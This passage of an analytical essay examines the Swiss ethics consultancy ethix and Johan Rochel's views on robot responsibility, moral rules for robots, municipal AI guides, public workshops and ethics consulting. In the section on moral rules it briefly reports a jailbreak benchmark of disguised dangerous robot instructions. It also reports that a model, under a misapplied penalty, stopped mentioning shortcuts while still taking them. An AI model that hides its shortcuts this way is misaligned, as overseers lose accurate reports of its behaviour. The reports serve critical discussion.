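2. Robots do not set their own goals. They carry out what people have chosen for them.
3. So a robot can cause harm, but it cannot be responsible for it.
4. So a human must always be responsible.

The last step doesn't follow without a further premise. Lightning isn't responsible for the fires it causes, and often no human is either. Rochel's 2019 list of risks included gaps in responsibility, so he presumably doesn't think a responsible person always exists. His conclusion makes more sense as a demand that nobody deploy a robot unless some person will answer for it. The German edition, SATW's *Ethik in der Robotik*, obscures this point by translating "responsible" with a word that means "conscientious".

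Rochel divides responsibility among the designer, who decides what the robot can do; the manufacturer, who may build it badly; and the user, who may misuse it. He concedes that this is harder with robots that learn from experience, because it is difficult to reconstruct how they came to behave as they do, but he thinks the usual categories still work. He argues that a robot cannot be a moral agent as long as its designers' choices predetermine its decisions.

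That condition is difficult to apply to robots that run on learned models. Nobody wrote instructions for how Apollo's fingers should close on each bracket. The developers shaped the behaviour by choosing the training data, the objective and the tests, but they could not have foreseen every movement. If "predetermine" implies foresight, the condition is not met. If it only means that the designers' choices caused the behaviour, it doesn't rule out moral agency, since parents' choices also shape children who later become responsible adults.

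None of this makes the robot responsible. A machine that chose its moves by rolling dice would be unpredictable too, and nobody would blame it. The premise that robots don't set goals also still holds, though it is less clear-cut than it was. "Pick up the next bracket" is a means for the model that tracks the job and a goal for the model that moves the hands, but people still decided that the job was to sort brackets. If a future robot could reconsider that as well, the premise would be false. Rochel mentions that people often connect autonomy with self-awareness, but a robot could conceivably revise its goals without being self-aware.

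The conclusion is better supported than the argument given for it suggests. Employers often have to answer for what their employees do, even though employees are moral agents, and a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody planned. Likewise, a company that chooses to use a robot and profits from it can be accountable for the results, whether or not we consider the robot autonomous.

Assigning blame is harder. If Apollo dropped a bracket on someone's foot, the fault might lie in Apptronik's hardware, either of Google's models or the way Mercedes had arranged the bins. The companies would need to agree in advance on who compensates the injured person, and keep records detailed enough to find the cause.

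### Should robots follow moral rules?

Rochel thinks a robot can act morally if people program it to, although it doesn't understand what it is doing the way a human would. In his *Horizons* debate with Lenzen, he divides the work into three tasks: choosing between an ethics of consequences and one of duties, agreeing on rules, and making the robot able to obey them.

Lenzen begins with Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction author who tried out simple laws for robots in his stories and kept finding that morality was too complex for them. She doesn't expect learning from data to solve the problem. An algorithm can learn that killing time is acceptable and killing people isn't, but without common sense it doesn't really understand either. Algorithms may also carry out a task in a way nobody wanted, as when the gods granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his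 food did too. She regards human supervision and retraining as a weak substitute for a real moral compass. She thinks artificial morality would tempt people to use robots in situations the robots can't handle, and would add to the confusion about what robots are.

AI has changed since this exchange, which affects each of Rochel's tasks differently. Choosing between consequences and duties now seems less important as a first step, because developers can describe a mixture of values in ordinary language and train a model on that description, though somebody still has to decide what goes into it. Carré mentions one such text, Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which sets out Claude's values.

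Consensus is as difficult to reach as before. A company can write a constitution without the agreement of the people its model will affect, so the canvas rightly includes the question of who determined the rules. Rochel thinks each context needs its own discussion, since a care robot and an autonomous weapon need different rules. Misselhorn, in the interview with Perfil, also distinguishes areas where machines may make moral decisions from those where they may not. She thinks that if machines were ever to decide about life and death, the state should define the algorithms, but that even the state may not choose principles that involve sacrificing innocent people. She answers the question of who decides more clearly than Rochel does, and she recognises that agreement alone doesn't make a rule acceptable.

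In 2022, Rochel called the technical task crucial and unsolved. Part of it has since seen progress. With its new robot model, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous instructions to a robot as normal requests. 凤凰网 reports that the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. The result doesn't apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved Apollo's hands. The test measures whether a model resists manipulation, but Rochel's task was broader, because the robot would have to judge the consequences of its actions even when nobody is trying to trick it.

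He also wanted robots to behave in ways people can explain and predict. Testing a learned model can help people predict how often it will fail, but it can't show why it failed on a particular occasion.

Some of Lenzen's criticism is out of date. She compared artificial morality to the output of language models, which she called often banal and sometimes completely wrong, but that no longer describes the best models fairly. Her Midas problem remains. In Google's training run for Gemini 4 Argon, the misapplied penalty on shortcuts led the model to mention them less often, but it kept taking them. Whether today's models understand morality is still disputed, and good answers don't settle the question.

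Lenzen's warning about temptation has become more relevant, because people are more likely to trust a robot that usually behaves well. A hospital might see a 99.5% score and put the robot on a night ward, where the main danger is a confused patient climbing out of bed rather than a malicious prompt. Rochel doesn't recommend this. He calls the ability to respect rules a *prerequisite* for using robots around people, so a robot without it shouldn't be used there. Lenzen fears that buyers will treat this ability as sufficient.

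Lenzen's objection doesn't remove the need for rules. A robot that lifts patients needs limits on how it handles them even if it has no moral understanding, and someone has to choose those limits. Lenzen could accept this as long as nobody called the result morality. Rochel already agrees that the robot doesn't understand what it is doing. He could meet much of her concern by describing the robot as following its makers' rules, and by having the makers state where they have tested it and where nobody should use it.

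## How ethix works with companies, institutions and citizens

Ethix works with organisations that build or buy technology and with members of the public. The Migros Pioneer Fund supported both kinds of work. According to Migros, ethix was to develop tools with start-ups, test partners and experts, and to hold events where interested people could join the discussion. Since that support ended, ethix has presumably relied more on fees or other grants.

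### What a client gets

In his 2019 talk in Rapperswil, Rochel named five formats for companies and institutions, though he explained little about them on his slides. The first is an ethical risk assessment, which would presumably cover the six areas of risk he applied to the smart-camera company Cubera and identify where the client's product could do harm. Another is the identification of values, in which a team works out what it cares about. A company making a health app might find that it wants both early diagnosis and strict privacy, and would then have to decide which to prioritize when it can't have both.

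Rochel also offered ethics training for managers and staff. A recent example is his 90-minute webinar for heads of social and care institutions, which ARTISET's *L'éthique de l'IA* advertises for Thursday 5 March, a date that matches the 2026 calendar. It takes up to 80 people and costs 90 or 110 Swiss francs. Participants learn how ethics relates to law and compliance, then go through the three circles. According to the title, they will learn to affirm their technology choices "with confidence". This is an odd aim for an ethics course, since managers who understand the risks might reasonably become less confident.

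The remaining formats, which Rochel called new, are an ethical point of contact and an ethicist in residence. A point of contact would be someone employees can turn to with questions, for instance when an engineer's manager wants to reuse customer data. Rochel illustrated the residency with a picture from an article on artists' residencies, so he probably meant an ethicist who works inside the organisation for a time. This format fits his view of ethics best, because a resident can notice decisions that nobody would think to take to a consultant, though the resident may also come to share the team's assumptions.

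### Guides for municipalities in Vaud

The best-documented mandate came from a public authority. In *Utilisation responsable de l'IA* (2023), a talk in the canton of Vaud, Rochel suggested that municipalities pool their resources on generative AI and get outside help identifying values and analysing cases. He said this would strengthen their legitimacy and minimise risks. In early 2025, the town of Yverdon-les-Bains started a project along these lines with the Union des Communes Vaudoises (UCV), the association of the canton's municipalities. They engaged Rochel, in his role as co-director of ethix, to write the documents.

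*Intelligence artificielle et communes vaudoises* (Rochel, 2025) contains a memo for employees and a strategy guide for elected officials and department heads. Municipalities discussed the drafts at a workshop in Yverdon in January 2025, and any municipality can adapt the finished texts. Rochel presented them in June 2025 in *L'IA générative dans la commune* (2025).

Under the memo, employees must never enter personal data into a generative AI tool, and deleting a surname doesn't make a document anonymous. Employees are responsible for any AI-generated content they use. If a tool drafts a decision about who gets a market stall, the employee must still be able to justify it. Rochel and Evéquoz had asked the same of engineers, and the memo extends that requirement to the people who use a system.

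The memo estimates that an employee with some practice could save only 10 minutes on a task that used to take an hour. It also recommends that employees check whether a tool is worth using. For example, if they would first have to anonymise a document and that takes more than 10 minutes, they save no time.

The strategy guide, which the UCV also published separately as *Quelle strategie pour l’intelligence artificielle dans ma commune ?*, recommends training first. In Yverdon, the executive had one hour of it and department heads could choose to attend two. A municipality that wants to go further then follows six steps:

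1. Find out who already uses AI tools, and how well.
2. Agree on a plan, a budget and a pilot department.
3. Tell the staff what will happen.
4. Test the tools in the pilot department.
5. Discuss the results and decide whether to extend the test.
6. Review the improvements and what they cost.

Rochel gives municipalities a chance to say no. Before the first step, they should ask whether anyone is motivated, whether the executive will pay for a test, and whether the IT staff agree. But these criteria concern the administration's readiness, not whether residents want the project or could be worse off because of it. Residents are involved at the end of the process, when the municipality tells them how its services have improved.

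This gap is bigger for some tools than for others. A resident has little at stake when an employee uses AI to tidy up slides. But the guide also lists chatbots that could take people through a procedure such as naturalisation. *Wie Schweizer Firmen KI verantwortungsbewusst einsetzen* (Kugler, 2026) describes a chatbot that the digital agency Liip built for questions about Zurich's city administration. In one test, its answers scored 73% for factual correctness. About two thirds of the queries came from city employees, who can often recognise a wrong answer. Someone applying for citizenship may not recognise one, and could miss a deadline. A municipality could reduce this risk by having residents try the chatbot before it goes live and giving them a say in whether it does.

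### Three public workshops

Ethix's public events include a breakfast discussion, *Diversity & Exclusion?*, about whether digital hiring tools lead to new forms of discrimination. Three of its workshops are documented in more detail.

At a 2019 workshop, about 50 people looked for topics that candidates should address in that year's Swiss parliamentary elections. The workshop was part of the Winterkongress, a congress held by the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft. ethix's *Feedback zum Workshop am Winterkogress 2019* (2019) reports that participants used the Public Discourse Canvas, with which a group identifies topics, then values, then conflicts between those values, and finally who should lead the debate.

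The topics included the security of electronic voting and whether digitalisation divides the generations. Ethix grouped the values under freedom, equality, security and property, and noted that freedom seemed to matter most. That may reflect the audience more than the Swiss public, since people at a digital rights congress tend to care about freedom online.

One of the six conflicts was between ease of use and self-determination. A product that remembers your habits is convenient but gives you less control. Another was between property and transparency, because cryptocurrencies let people hide wealth from the state while others want to know how wealth is distributed. The canvas treats these conflicts alike, though they call for different responses. A designer can ease the first by letting users see and delete what the product remembers. The second needs a political decision, because transparency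 would require the state to take away the privacy that owners want.

When considering who should lead the debate, ethix compared the political parties' positions and found no main theme. It concluded that it couldn't reach a broad public alone and needed citizens to confront candidates with these topics. It then revised the canvas so other groups could hold their own discussions. Ethix wrote its account before the election, so it could not report whether any candidate responded.

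Rochel led a workshop in Zurich in 2021 for the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation that promotes trust in digital technology. The 25 participants discussed what they expected from companies that develop AI. *Expectations for the private sector in AI ethics* (Zahn, 2021) also reports the responses to an online form that people could fill in before the workshop. Respondents thought ethics was very important in AI and that companies were doing too little about it. They said they tried hard to consider ethics in their own digital behaviour, but admitted they would probably still use an unethical service if it benefited them. The form was open to anyone, and the results aren't statistically significant.

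At the workshop, participants drew up a wishlist. They wanted companies to:

- disclose which AI systems they use, why, and how they train them
- adapt their risk management to new technologies
- identify vulnerable groups
- make ethics part of the company culture at every level, and adjust incentives where they can put principles into practice
- consider ethics early in the design and throughout a product's life

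They asked the state for good conditions for open innovation and for research into the consequences of technology. They also wanted the public to become more digitally literate, since customers who don't know what to ask put little pressure on companies. Zahn concedes that demanding action was much easier than explaining what to do. A lender told to "identify vulnerable groups", for example, still doesn't know what to do once it has found that its software treats one of them worse.

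The Zurich University of the Arts worked with ethix on four online workshops between January and March 2021. *Ich, wir & Digitalität* (Axelsson, Soldenhoff et al., 2022) is a guide based on the workshop material. For artists who use AI, it includes questions about who selected the training data, whom they left out and how to credit the people whose work went into it.

In another exercise, participants imagined that by 2030 the university had a "Ministry for Digital Justice" with an anonymous reporting office. They had to think of the complaints it would receive and decide how to spend 150,000 francs on preventing them. The fixed budget is useful because it forces people to choose between good causes.

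The workshop on the limits of the human used risk mapping. Participants imagined possible futures for a technology-based art project and placed each one according to how likely it was and how serious its effects would be. The more likely and harmful the outcome, the more caution it called for. The method helps a group set priorities, but it can only rank outcomes someone has thought of.

Nina Bruderer and Henriette-Friederike Herm raise a related problem in an interview in the guide. Asked about the greatest injustices in the digital world, they say that people first need ways out of their own homogeneous "bubble" to discover them. They want the university to talk to those who don't fit its standards, including about admissions and scholarships. This is a fair criticism of any ethics workshop whose participants are volunteers. For example, people who can't get online couldn't have attended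 an online workshop, though they would have had plenty to report to the ministry.

### Does ethics pay?

Rochel's 2019 presentation also made a business case for innovation ethics. He listed the opportunities it offers as funding, more efficient teams, a better reputation, coherent communication, a stronger company culture, and staff recruitment and motivation. His slides included no figures for any of them.

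The argument from reputation depends on customers rewarding good conduct or punishing bad conduct. The respondents to the Swiss Digital Initiative's form cared about ethics but still expected to use unethical services. If other customers are like them, a company risks less by behaving badly, which weakens the argument. Recruitment may give companies a better reason to behave ethically, at least where skilled engineers are scarce and can choose between employers. Ethics work could help or hurt a company's funding, since one investor may welcome a risk assessment as protection against lawsuits while another objects to the delay.

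Kugler, who describes how four companies approach responsible AI, says that ethics takes time and money at first but saves companies a great deal of effort later if they document their decisions from the start. He also points out that the EU's AI Act requires risk management that others can follow. Part of the saving therefore comes from regulation, since a company that never had to show its records to anyone would gain less from keeping them.

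Kugler gives an example, with no stated connection to ethix, in which ethics and business interests coincide. The clothing company Walbusch tells customers when its system has processed their email automatically, and asks them to reply if the system made a mistake. Customers get an honest explanation and an easy way to object, and Walbusch learns from their corrections where the system fails.

The start-up in Bourban and Rochel's example is in a different position because it makes its money by tracking people. Its founders might hire ethix to improve their reputation, but the business case gives them no reason to stop tracking people if ethix advises it. The business case is therefore a better argument for starting ethical reflection than for acting on its conclusions.

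### Can a paid adviser question the project?

An adviser who often told clients to abandon their projects would probably have fewer clients. This can affect even an honest adviser's advice, because the adviser may take the project as given and concentrate on improving it.

Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, argues that the problem goes beyond individual advisers. She distinguishes three ways the AI industry uses ethics to regulate itself: writing codes of conduct, designing products to fit them, and checking compliance through boards and audits. All three require people to keep asking what the rules mean in a particular case and whether they are the right rules. Companies leave little room for this, because it takes time and may lead to restrictions.

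Alpsancar draws on a 2019 study of Silicon Valley by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd to discuss hired ethicists. The study found that companies hired ethics staff mainly to avoid a bad reputation, legal penalties or regulation. Such staff can't act against the company's commercial interests. Alpsancar concludes that the ethicists' work ends up supporting what the company was already doing instead of pointing to alternatives.

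The criticism applies most directly to the ethicist in residence, who would work under similar conditions. As an outside organisation, ethix can refuse a client more easily than an employee can give up a job, though it still needs income. Much of Alpsancar's evidence concerns very large American companies. A Swiss municipality has different incentives, since it answers to voters and has no profits to protect.

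Like Rochel, she thinks design decisions must at least be justifiable, and she wants engineers to make a habit of ethical reflection. But she also wants public scrutiny of high-risk systems, and she wants those affected to take part in decisions with serious potential effects. She discusses a proposal to introduce new technologies as social experiments, with provisional rules and time to find out whether people can or should adapt to them. The pilot phase in the Vaud guide resembles such an experiment, except that the administration both runs it and judges the results.

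Neither Rochel nor ethix seems to have replied to Alpsancar, but some of their public statements are relevant to her criticism. Rochel opened a lecture in Fribourg, *Les défis éthiques de ChatGPT* (2023), with a disclaimer about his different institutional "hats". The disclaimer helps an audience judge his advice, though it doesn't remove a conflict of interest.

Rochel's co-founder, Strub, has called for outside control of AI tools in politics. In *Plus participatif, plus inclusif, plus démocratique?* (2024), a talk that the Swiss Social Democratic Party put on its website, he recommended either quality control or a system of authorisation and monitoring. He also wanted political actors to label the AI tools they use, and the authorities to keep democratic processes accessible offline. The 2021 workshop that Rochel led came to a compatible conclusion. As Zahn puts it, relying on companies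 alone is unlikely to improve matters, because unethical conduct might be very lucrative in the short term.

These statements are a good answer to the suspicion that ethix offers its advice as a substitute for regulation, but they don't show what ethix does when a paying client has a project that nobody should build. A published case in which ethix told a client to stop, including what the client then did, would be much better evidence.

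### A test of a similar canvas

The accounts of ethix's workshops mainly record what people discussed, and don't measure whether anyone later acted differently. *Ethics-by-Design Canvas* (Berney, Hardebolle and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest available test, which is of a different tool. The tool is a sheet that helps designers find ethical risks under five headings: welfare, fairness, autonomy, privacy and sustainability. Next to each risk, the group writes a way to reduce it. The sheet is meant to counter "ethical blindness", the failure to notice that a decision has an ethical side.

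The study took place in a master's course on information systems at the University of Neuchâtel, where students worked in small groups on prototypes of digital products. Of the 32 students, 26 agreed to take part in the research. They learned about the canvas in a four-hour lecture on ethical issues before the project began. In the fourth week, they used it on their own prototypes for two hours and got comments from other groups.

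Students rated the canvas 5.73 for usefulness, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Together the groups found 61 risks and 59 ways to reduce them. To measure ethical sensitivity, the researchers had students map the ethical risks of information systems before the project and again in week ten. The maps' average quality score rose from 2.35 to 4.38 out of 8, though the paper's table gives the starting score as 2.53. At the start, 20 of the 26 students mentioned privacy, but few mentioned fairness, welfare or sustainability. By the end, at least nine mentioned each of the five headings.

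Berney and colleagues describe no comparison group and acknowledge that the scores reflect the whole learning experience, so the improvement may have come from the lecture or the rest of the course. The maps also partly test memory. A student who remembered the five headings could get a better score without being any better at spotting an unfamiliar risk.

Some groups did change their designs. One had planned to connect users with each other but kept them anonymous instead because of the risk to privacy. This is closer to what ethix hopes to achieve than a higher score on a map. But the researchers didn't test whether the revised prototypes were better for users, or whether groups without the canvas would have made similar changes. The students also had no investors or paying customers, so they risked much less by giving up a feature than a start-up might.
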